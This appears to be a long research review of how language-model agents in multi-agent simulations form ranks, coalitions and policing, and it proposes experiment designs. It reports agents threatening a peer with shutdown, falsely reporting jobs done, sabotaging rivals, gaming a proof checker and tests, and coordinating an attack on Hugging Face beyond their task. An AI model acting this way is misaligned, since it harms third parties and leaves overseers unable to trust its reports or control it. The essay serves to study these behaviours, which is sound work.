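Some rankings appear by chance. Suppose an observer notes which agent gives way more often in each of the six pairs in the team of four. Each pair has two possible results, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. In 24 of these (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), the agents can be ranked from first to last. The rest contain a loop, such as the writer yielding to the tester, the tester to the programmer and the programmer to the writer. If coin tosses decided each pair, 37.5% of teams would therefore have a full ranking.

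One ranked team is weak evidence, but all five teams would be ranked by chance only about 0.7% of the time (0.375⁵). The ranking should also last. If the observer ranked a team again after another ten jobs, a random order would have only a 1 in 24 chance of matching the earlier one.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning formed lasting orders of this kind in a game that rewarded dominance. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about language models. It examines whether agents reproduce the rural society that the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described, in which obligations are strongest among relatives and weaken with social distance.

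Ji and colleagues simulated 18 agents. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, made speeches and proposed how to divide their labour among three goods. An agent could make proposals for itself and up to three others, but nobody could enforce them. An agent got a high score for "decision authority" if the others' final choices closely matched what it had proposed to them.

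Authority was unevenly spread and stayed that way. It went mainly to agents that made many proposals. Agents that had gained more from the goods, or whose speeches were more complex, had no clear advantage. The link between proposals and authority follows partly from how authority was defined, because an agent that proposed nothing to others scored zero.

A high score also doesn't prove influence. The agents soon settled into specialised work, so an agent that advised a specialist to continue its current work would have scored well even if the specialist had ignored it. Authority could also stay uneven while a different agent held the most each round, so showing a stable order would require tracking the same agents across rounds.

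Ji and colleagues say the order emerged without any knowledge of Fei's theory or any culture-specific rules. Their prompts leave out Fei's theory but contain a good deal of general theory about status. After each round, an agent rated what others had done on five scales, including how much respect an action showed and how much it was an attempt to command. It then judged the others morally and updated its trust in them, following triggers the researchers took from social identity theory. The researchers also fixed the families and the agents' starting ties.

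Removing the ratings, the moral judgments and the record of trust cut average authority by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini are identical to three decimal places on several measures, which is unlikely for two different models, so the Gemini result is safer to rely on. Specialisation hardly changed. The agents apparently divided up the work on their own, but much of their influence over one another depended on prompts that kept drawing their attention to respect, command and trust.

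### Leaders by vote and by title

A group can also create a rank openly by electing a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of agents that harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. In most runs with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and four were voters. The prompts gave the candidates different values, from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each cycle, every candidate proposed a policy, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. All eight agents saw the winning policy before deciding in private how much to take.

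Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader, but that average includes some very bad fixed leaders. In one set of GPT-4o runs, groups with elected leaders harvested about 179 units, compared with 221 under a fixed leader that valued the group's welfare and 101 under a competitive one. Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad candidates out of office.

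How much the agents deferred to their leaders is unclear. The leaderless groups had no policy to follow, so having a policy may have helped the other groups more than the rank of the agent that wrote it. The fixed competitive leader also took about 35 of the resource's 100 units per cycle, which could ruin the group even if no other agent followed its example.

Voters strongly preferred candidates that valued the group's welfare, and competitive candidates often got no votes. Yet losing elections didn't exclude competitive agents from the discussion. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents mentioned each candidate by name or nominated it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, group-minded candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The score measures attention more than status, because an agent might name a competitive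 candidate to criticise it.

The office carried some power because only the leader saw the true harvest figures and could misreport them to the others, so a self-interested agent would have had a reason to want the office. But the researchers chose the candidates and their values, so the experiment can't show whether agents would have sought office without being asked.

Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups' prompts named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Other groups' prompts listed which teams to form, or just told the agents to organise themselves into teams. The choice of prompt "did not make much difference", and all the games were bad. This suggests that the title wasn't very useful, but it doesn't show whether the agents deferred to the chief executive. They may have ignored it, or they may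 have obeyed it and found that its assignments were no better than their own.

### How agents treat a peer that refuses

Rank also matters for how an agent treats those below it. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in a fictional analytics company, where it needed a colleague called Atlas to do a small job, such as tidying a data file. Atlas always politely refused. The agent could then write to Atlas again, report that the job had failed or report that it was done. The scenario included a warning that Atlas would be decommissioned if it didn't perform. Their test, Manager Coercion Bench, rates the pressure in the agent's messages on a nine-level scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

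In the basic version, the agent was a coordinator with no stated authority over Atlas. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60. The agent had to label each message in this version with its rung on the ladder, so seeing the ladder may have prompted the threats. When the researchers hid the ladder, the four non-Claude models still made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations.

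Making the agent Atlas's manager instead of its peer increased threats, although the instructions never called for pressure. With the ladder hidden, those four models threatened Atlas in 166 of 240 conversations (69%), up from 109 (45%). The increase appeared in all ten office tasks and in every model except Gemini, which already threatened Atlas in most conversations.

Only Grok and Gemini falsely reported that the job was done. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure. When they could report failure, Grok made no false reports and Gemini made one. The false reports had little to do with rank. Being able to report failure did not reduce the threats.

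Ozerov, commenting on the study on an online forum, suggested that some threats may have been friendly warnings. The agent had read that Atlas would be decommissioned if it kept refusing, and in one message it told Atlas this and added, "Perform the task to keep running." Ozerov supported giving the agent a tool that could wipe Atlas, because using it would be hard to interpret as a warning.

The agents may also have known they were being tested. DeepSeek was the only model whose full reasoning the researchers could read. It recognised a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a coordinator, a difference that chance could produce in a sample this small. It threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation under both titles, so recognising the test can't account for most of its threats. But it tended to reach the top rung when it recognised a test, and Brazilek and colleagues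 accept that awareness might encourage coercion.

The behaviour counts as permitted, because the agents could apply pressure but nobody told them to. It shows what agents do with a rank they are given, but isn't evidence that they want one. Atlas refused every time, so it is also unclear from this behaviour whether a subordinate would give way to a manager sooner than to an equal.

### A test of striving for rank

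Deference has the best support of the three claims, though the clearest cases come from prompts that told agents whose judgment mattered more. The evidence for a stable order among language models is weak. None of these experiments tested whether agents strive for rank, because the researchers assigned every title, candidacy and management job. Barkett warns that status-seeking agents might deceive one another, but measured only deference in the thesis.

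A test would have to let agents give something up for a rank that brings them no other benefit. Suppose the team of four builds ten websites in a row, and each agent can take 20 actions per job. Before each job, any agent may use two of its actions to bid for the title of "lead", and the software picks one of the bidders at random. The lead gets no extra money, votes or information. The prompts would have to avoid mentioning ambition or competition.

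The researcher could vary whether everyone or only the holder knows who holds the position, and whether it is called "lead" or "slot B", using each of the four combinations in a quarter of the runs. Status depends on recognition by others, so an agent that seeks it should bid mostly for the public "lead". If agents bid in 40% of cases for a public "lead" and 5% in the other three versions, they would seem to be bidding for recognition. If they bid as often for a secret "slot B" as for a public "lead", they are probably just using whatever option the software offers.

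Agents might also bid for the title because they believe a lead would help the team. The researcher could check for this by adding a version in which each agent may instead spend the same two actions to make a teammate the lead. An agent that cares only about coordination should be nearly as willing to spend the actions on a capable teammate as on itself.

To test for competition, the researcher could also plant work of known quality under the lead's name and have the losing bidders review it. If they rejected sound work from the lead more often than the same work from an agent without the title, they would be harming a peer because of its rank. To find out whether they wanted the rank for themselves, the researcher could then tell half of them that the position would never open again. Bidders that hoped to take it would then have less reason to keep rejecting good work.

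## Alliances in simulated societies that run for days

Agents can hold a grudge or keep a promise only if they meet more than once. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could rob each other, pass laws and vote to delete a member of their group.

### Credits, energy and a 70% vote

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents have over 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, paying and fighting. Each starts with three credits and an energy level that constantly falls. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and it needs credits to recharge. It can earn them in regular contests, where agents present their recent work and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a peer for credits or steal them.

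Every agent keeps a dated record of events, a diary and a list of relationships. The relationships appear in its prompt at every turn, under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions", so the agent doesn't have to search its other records to identify whom it distrusts.

Any of the ten resident agents can propose a law, which passes if at least 70% of them support it, counting the proposer. A separate administrator agent then carries out the law, and can amend the constitution, create an agent or remove one. Seven agents can therefore remove any of the other three, and any four can block a law.

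If the rule counts only living agents, it protects individuals better as the town shrinks. With four, five or six agents left, removing one against its will requires the votes of all the others. With three left, 70% is 2.1 votes, so all three, including the target, would have to agree.

### What the prompts asked for

The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the prompts also gave agents reasons for conflict. Each agent had a need for "influence", which it could satisfy by publishing good work or by "social dominance", with punching and intimidation among the examples. Some of the ten job descriptions encouraged conflict more directly. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary, and the resource strategist was told to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals".

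Every agent was therefore rewarded for violence, and the conflict mediator was nearly instructed to use it. Alliances were rewarded too, because votes decided both grants and laws, but nobody told the agents to ally against a peer. Prompts like these would probably fail PIMMUR's Minimal-Control condition.

The prompt also included a warning, in capitals, that the agent would die without energy, and gave it the ultimate goal of living and thriving. This makes any fight over credits harder to interpret. The agent may be pursuing the goal it was given, or it may be continuing a kind of survival story that is common in its training data. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by keeping the rules but changing the wording, so that an agent with no energy "goes offline" and the prompt mentions neither death nor a civilisation. If the agents then fought much less, the survival story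 would have caused much of the fighting.

### Five towns with the same rules

Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's post about the study, *Emergence World*. The other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Model | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
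| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | All four | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Crime and survival were only loosely related. The Gemini agents' crimes included 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, according to Verdict, yet none of them died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but all died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. All the Grok agents died within about four days. Agents in this simulation die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so these deaths don't show that the Grok agents set out to eliminate each other. Theft may have contributed, since a robbed agent can't pay to recharge.

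The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though they were instructed in their prompt to weigh each proposal rather than approve everything. The voting procedure may have hidden some dissent, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer. But if only one of the nine voters opposed a proposal and the voting order was random, that agent would still vote before the sixth approval two times out of three. Open disagreement was therefore probably rare, which fits conformity among the agents better than competition.

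One of the Claude town's first laws was an "Inaction Tax", which took credits from agents deemed stagnant. Flora, the resource strategist, proposed it, in line with a job description that called for making inaction expensive. Seven agents could use such a law to live off the other three, but the final distribution of credits gives no sign that this happened. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed one.

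The Claude agents sent 18 messages in which they falsely claimed to have no credits and asked peers for help, more than the agents of any other town. These lies exploited other agents' generosity, but each was for the sender's own benefit. The count exaggerates how often the agents lied, because a lie sent to five peers counts five times. All 29 messages that a classifier flagged in that town came from about six episodes.

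### Offers to harm a third agent

The best evidence on coalitions against a particular agent comes from an audit of what agents offered each other. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search 70,489 logged actions for misconduct and checked its findings against payment and vote records. They defined bribery as paying an agent to harm or pressure a third party.

The Grok town produced five offers of this kind and about 25 offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, no bribe led to the harm it was meant to pay for. Either the payment never arrived, or the recipient returned it or didn't do as asked. The check confirmed only two vote trades. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without payment. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote, then publicly rejected the deal and refunded them.

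As in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, agents talked about scheming far more often than they schemed successfully. But the audit looked for a payment followed by harm, so it would miss an alliance that needed no payment, such as two agents attacking a neighbour they both resent. The paper's tables also count crimes by attacker, not by victim, so they can't show whether several agents targeted the same victim.

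The paper prints part of the Grok town's log, in which the fighting looks like a series of separate feuds. On the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor, which hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over its "stagnant pitches" and then robbed it. Anchor replied by threatening Flora with a "town-wide conflict bounty". The printed log contains no message in which Blackbox and Flora agree to attack Anchor. The bounty would have invited other agents to form a coalition against Flora, but in the printed log Anchor only threatens to use it.

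### The mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Tech Monitor reports that the company described "factional conflict" in the town. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count by agent. Stansberry Research's investor newsletter *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death* describes them as the town's rulers, who used arson, theft and assault to stay in power.

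A newsletter is a weak source for this, and two frequent offenders aren't a coalition unless they coordinated their attacks. The third Gemini agent, a conflict mediator named Anchor, committed only three crimes, so running on the same model was not enough to make an agent join them.

The crime counts are uncertain. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's count by agent is much lower, and neither document explains the difference. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 in one place and 56 in another.

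Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. Part of their evidence is that crimes fell from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. But the agents' jobs changed as well. Grok agents held all ten jobs in their own town, while in the mixed town Gemini agents were the conflict mediator and resource strategist, the jobs of Anchor and Flora in the feud above. Giving each model every job in turn would show how much of the drop came from the neighbours.

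The other evidence comes from Kade, a Claude agent that committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade listed these fires in a threat to Flora, then stole from Flora twice. Kade did nothing else of this kind in 4,122 actions.

The company's post suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well, because Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home. If Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, it would presumably also have robbed agents that had done it no harm. Chance could also explain why Kade committed no crimes in the Claude town. If it had one such outburst per 4,122 actions on average, there would be about a 64% probability of none in the 1,826 actions it took there. But the other nine agents in that town also committed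 no crimes, which makes chance less likely.

Kade's message is still good evidence that an agent can hold a grudge against a particular peer and act on it days later. But Kade acted alone, so this was not an alliance.

### A vote for one's own removal

The study's best-known event also happened in the mixed town. According to Emergence AI, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after relationships and government there had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". In Rehm's controlled exile votes, agents rarely approved their own removal unless a note said they had a duty to the community.

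A coalition can't be identified here, even though this looks like a group voting out a named member. Neither the paper nor the company's post reports who proposed the removal, how the other agents voted or how many were still alive. If Mira's vote was decisive, the votes already cast for removal fell just short of 70%. Either another agent had refused to support the removal, some agents hadn't voted yet, or so few agents were left that the removal needed the target's own vote.

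Even a well-organised vote against Mira might have been justified. The paper attributes 102 crimes to Mira, so the other agents could cite a rule and a long record of breaches. A vote to remove an agent with no crimes would be much better evidence of an alliance against a peer.

Stansberry Research describes an earlier event that looks more like exclusion. On the fourth day, a change in economic policy reportedly left three agents without energy, and Mira called their deaths a "successful purge". If a majority passed the policy knowing which agents it would kill, that majority was a coalition against three peers. But Mira may only have claimed credit for an accident, and Akkil and colleagues' paper doesn't mention a purge.

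The company released results from a second version in September 2026. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), Barkley reports that the company ran seven towns for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent.

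This could be an example of conformity turning a group against an innocent member, if the false information was about the agent they voted out. Barkley's article is unclear on whether it was. The researchers also introduced the misinformation campaigns themselves. Running matching towns without the campaigns would show whether agents vote to kill a peer when nobody has tried to mislead them.

### Records that outlive their authors

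In a long simulation, agents can also leave behind laws and documents that influence others after they have gone, even when those records are wrong. In the mixed town, agents approved the creation of a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the law as carried out. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, with a welcome protocol and a published letter. A false official accusation against a peer might last just as long.

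In *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, agents live on a grid, where they gather and exchange energy, reproduce and die after a limited lifespan. They can write texts, called artifacts, which stay on the grid for later agents to read and change. An agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Artifacts could let an alliance outlive its founders. For instance, a newcomer might read that an agent steals food and refuse to trade with it or its offspring.

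The researchers gave their agents scarce resources and real consequences, which they thought earlier simulations lacked. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided labour and attempted to form governments. The researchers traced differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. The cooperation is evidence against the idea that the struggle to survive always turns agents against each other. But it doesn't rule out coalitions against a peer, because a group can cooperate well among its own members and still refuse food to an outsider.

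*TerraLingua* relies on an "AI Anthropologist" to find such patterns. This set of language-model analyses labels the behaviour of agents and groups from the logs, without influencing the simulation. The logs are too long for people to read, but Akkil and colleagues' audit shows why automated labels need checking. Their classifier flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deception, but the records confirmed only 12. Seven others were not deception, and nine could be neither confirmed nor ruled out. Some of the flagged actions were truthful reports of another agent's theft or arson. A model that labels a group of agents a "coalition" could make similar mistakes, so researchers should compare its labels with the agents' votes, payments and attacks.

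### What a longer run adds, and what only more runs can add

Much of the striking behaviour in Emergence World began early. The Grok agents were taking revenge on each other within hours, and the Claude agents passed a dozen laws on the first day. By the end of the first week, the crime totals had clearly diverged. A few later events, such as Kade's revenge on the tenth day and Mira's vote, could hardly have happened in a short experiment, but each happened once, in one town.

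Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but reported only one run of each, which they considered representative. They say the general outcome for each model was the same every time, so the contrast between the Claude and Grok towns is unlikely to be an accident. They don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. Angelo (2026) called Claude "the safest" in the headline of a Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, but Akkil and colleagues say their results can't rank the models. They chose all four models partly for their low cost instead of using each company's flagship, which might behave differently.

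Emergence AI sells AI agent products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In its post, the company uses these results to argue that future AI systems need formally verified safeguards. It has also released prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its account of events such as Mira's removal.

Memory makes repeated runs more important. Suppose Flora and Mira happen to help each other on the first day. The software records a close bond, both agents see it in their prompts at every turn, and they help each other again. After 15 days, they may have a hundred friendly exchanges on record that all stem from one chance event. A two-week run with ten agents therefore provides only one observation of how a town develops, even if the agents take thousands of actions.

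Because the simulation keeps a complete record of its state, researchers could run a better experiment. They could save the mixed town just before Flora burned Kade's home for the second time, then run 40 copies from that point, letting the fire happen in 20 and having the software prevent it in the other 20. If Kade robbed Flora in 15 of the copies with the fire and only one of those without it, the fire would clearly have caused the theft. To find out how much the revenge depended on Kade's list of relationships, researchers could run more copies with the fire but with that list empty.

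The same method could test for a coalition. Researchers could save a town shortly before a vote on removing a member, run copies from that point, and hide the private messages between two of the accusers in half of the copies. If the target survived much more often in those copies, the messages would have helped cause its removal. Researchers could also erase the target's crimes from the record in some copies. If the others still voted it out just as often, they were probably not punishing it for those crimes.

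## Conflict and policing in teams at work

In Emergence AI's towns, agents needed credits to stay alive, and their prompts suggested intimidation as a way to gain influence. Most agents at work face neither pressure. They have a job to finish and peers that may help or get in the way. Conflicts between working agents are therefore a better guide to what a company should expect from its own teams, but researchers have described few in detail.

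### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based one of its experiments on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model had orders to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours.

Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's. Each agent was only following its orders, so this is good evidence that agents can mistake interference for hostility. They were right that the others were in their way, since the program could end up in just one language, but wrong about the motive. Although no prompt called for sabotage,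 the set-up counts as rewarded because an agent could finish its job only if the other two failed.

An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

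In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, then later restored their access and negotiated a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the job their users had set them. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

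Anthropic reports no case of two agents combining against the third, but it doesn't say whether it looked for one. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off both of the others, which would have been one against two. Anthropic's categories wouldn't reveal an alliance, because an episode in which two agents jointly locked out the third would presumably count as force. Someone would have to read the logs to check for alliances. If they found none in a model's 120 episodes, they could be 95% confident that alliances occur in fewer than about 2.5% of such conflicts, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.975¹²⁰, or just under 5%.

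The agents also had little reason to ally. Two agents that take over a budget can share it, but a program in Rust is no use to an agent told to write one in Go. An agent that helped defeat one rival would still have faced the other. A better test would give two agents the same language and the third a different one. If the two then locked out the third much more often than any one agent is locked out in the original version, their common goal would have produced an alliance.

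Sabotage seems to depend more on incompatible orders than on conflicting changes. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed changes that conflicted with a peer's, and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Anthropic mentions no sabotage in either case. However, those agents knew about each other from the start and could talk in a forum, which may also have prevented sabotage.

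In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding, so a hostile reviewer couldn't reject a peer's work alone. Anthropic describes no feuds among the reviewers. But an alliance would show up as objections to valid findings, and Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers made those.

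### Cheats and whistleblowers

Agents may also act against a peer because it has broken a rule. Google DeepMind found this by accident while studying how agents collaborate, and Paglieri and colleagues reported it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, describe the paper in detail.

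The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in a formal language that a program could check. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library where the system stored every accepted proof. In the prompt, the researchers forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that the checking program would accept a proof that redefined the symbols in a statement, which could make a hard conjecture trivially true. Its proofs went into the library, where other agents studied and copied the method. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

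| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working honestly until the problems ran out |

Whistleblowers outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14, but the two groups were not entirely distinct, because some of the converts also reported the flaw and suggested repairs. One agent, prover-beta, examined the library, told three peers that they had been "swindled", demanded disqualifications and began a boycott. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. According to The Next Web, the pattern also appeared in separate runs.

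Nobody had told the agents to police each other, but they stood to gain from it. Each problem closed for good once a proof was accepted, so cheating left fewer problems for the honest agents. One whistleblower, prover-phi, asked the organisers to cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems, which would have given it another chance to solve them. It had also guessed that it was in an alignment test, which may have encouraged it to object. Researchers could check whether agents care about the rule itself by giving each agent its own copy of the problems, so that one agent's cheating doesn't reduce the others' chances.

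The agents that switched to cheating may have had reasons other than conformity. One decided that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff" after watching peers cheat without consequence, which is a reasonable inference about enforcement. These agents were also losing problems to the cheaters every minute.

A peer's bad example may have little effect by itself. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents a software repair that they couldn't complete without changing a protected test they had been told to leave alone. In 53 valid episodes, agents read that a peer had changed the test without penalty, and none of them changed it. When agents received a forged message giving them permission, they changed the test in 3 of 52 episodes. These totals combine three models and three versions of the set-up, so each model's numbers are small. The models also differed from DeepMind's,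 but the contrast in results suggests that competition and the lack of enforcement did more than imitation to create converts.

Zhang also gave teams of three agents the same kind of task and a shared message board, and found that the agents usually checked a peer's claim before acting on it. That habit would protect an innocent agent from a false accusation, as long as the others could check the evidence themselves.

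### How policing differs from scapegoating

Prover-beta campaigned privately to disqualify the cheats. This could look like the start of a coalition against them, but the ban on cheating applied to everyone, and anyone could open a proof in the library and see what was wrong with it. The whistleblowers' demands were also proportionate, since they wanted to cancel credit that the cheats hadn't earned. It would have been scapegoating to accuse an agent whose proofs were sound, or to blame a single cheat for all 34 false solutions.

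The whistleblowers had almost no power. Their formal complaints went to an address that nobody read during the run, and they couldn't remove a false proof or penalise its author. Even with a vote, the 24 whistleblowers would have needed 27 more votes for a majority, most of them from the 62 agents that hadn't noticed anything. Clark reports that the researchers recommend ways to resolve disputes and graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. A team that adopts these should also require proof, or a majority could use the sanctions on an honest member.

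The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a smaller experiment in which the accusers had more power. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini, carried out a real study of random networks, with Agent A as coordinator. The others were an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads, and their roles changed from run to run. In six runs, Agent F received a secret briefing that presented five distortions of the data and the report as "non-negotiable scientific standards" and told it to distrust its teammates. It received no such briefing in the five control runs.

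Policing was part of the agents' instructions, unlike in DeepMind's experiment. The coordinator could order a correction, the auditor's job was to check everyone's work, and agents could edit each other's code. When agents detected a distortion, they first objected and cited the study's specification. Their next steps varied. In one run, F ignored six further demands from the coordinator, the analyst refused to use F's data, and the team handed in an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator wrote a program that kept restoring the correct version of F's code, and F wrote one that kept changing the others' results.

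These responses were aimed at F's faulty work, and the post describes no attempt to expel F or to reject anything it had done properly. This was fair to F, which had broken the specification but had also been misled about what good science required. If the team had kept rejecting F's work after F corrected it, that would have been evidence of hostility to F itself.

The teams were more likely to blame F too little than too much. When F was the analyst, it openly described its distortion as a methodological choice, and the auditor approved it because the documentation was in order. When F was the auditor, it used its position to change the other agents' code at least six times, and the final data were wrong. A rule-breaker with authority over the others may therefore be harder to stop than one without it.

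The post doesn't report whether agents accused F or anyone else in the five control runs. This is a serious gap because a team that objects to a saboteur might also object to an honest colleague. The agents in Heo and colleagues' kitchen did so when their prompt told them to look for whoever was causing problems. Six sabotage runs with one small model are also too few to estimate how often a team would respond in each way.

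### Pressure to help the group

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills in which many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that these agents had divided up the work of cheating on the test, which led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others led projects or recruited volunteers for experiments. The agents developed conventions for asking peers to wait and for vetoing a plan, and they freely shared discoveries that didn't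 help with their own tasks.

Few agents dissented, and the investigators describe no punishment of those that did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Many more agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One justified joining with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

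The agents put pressure on hesitant volunteers. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little budget left. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but apparently went ahead.

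The argument that these volunteers had little to lose was probably wrong. The agents thought a reviewer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such reviewer, so an agent could have passed by cheating. A mistaken belief shared by the whole group may therefore have persuaded some agents to give up a passing score.

This is the closest case in this section to a coalition against an innocent peer. The coordinator often appointed recruiters, who persuaded other agents to risk failure in the group's experiments. But those agents could refuse, and the recruiters wanted the information rather than the volunteers' failure. The set-up also created an incentive for this pressure, since the results might have helped everyone else pass.

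The agents sometimes came into conflict too. When one agent found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its request to wait, it suspected a reckless or hostile peer. After another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under a peer's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. Signatures could help prevent false blame by making it harder to post something damaging under another agent's name.

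No agent alerted a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that had considered it. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, by contrast, nearly a quarter of the agents objected. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of OpenAI's agents also saw no easy way to report anything, whereas every agent in DeepMind's experiment could see the false proofs and had somewhere to send a complaint.

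According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrator. Such training might make agents less likely to quarrel, but also more likely to obey a peer that told them to act against someone.

The investigators may have missed some cases of exclusion or retaliation. There were over 70,000 messages and files, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for much of the analysis. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

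### Blame and help over several weeks

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents running on models from several companies use computers to pursue broad goals. Kozobarich and Horwitz, regular viewers with no connection to the project, describe what they saw in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. When the agents had the goal of reducing global poverty, Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator, told a peer "Your goal is countermanded" and blamed problems on other models' logic and abilities. It may have wanted the rank or just thought the team needed a leader. They don't say whether the other agents obeyed.

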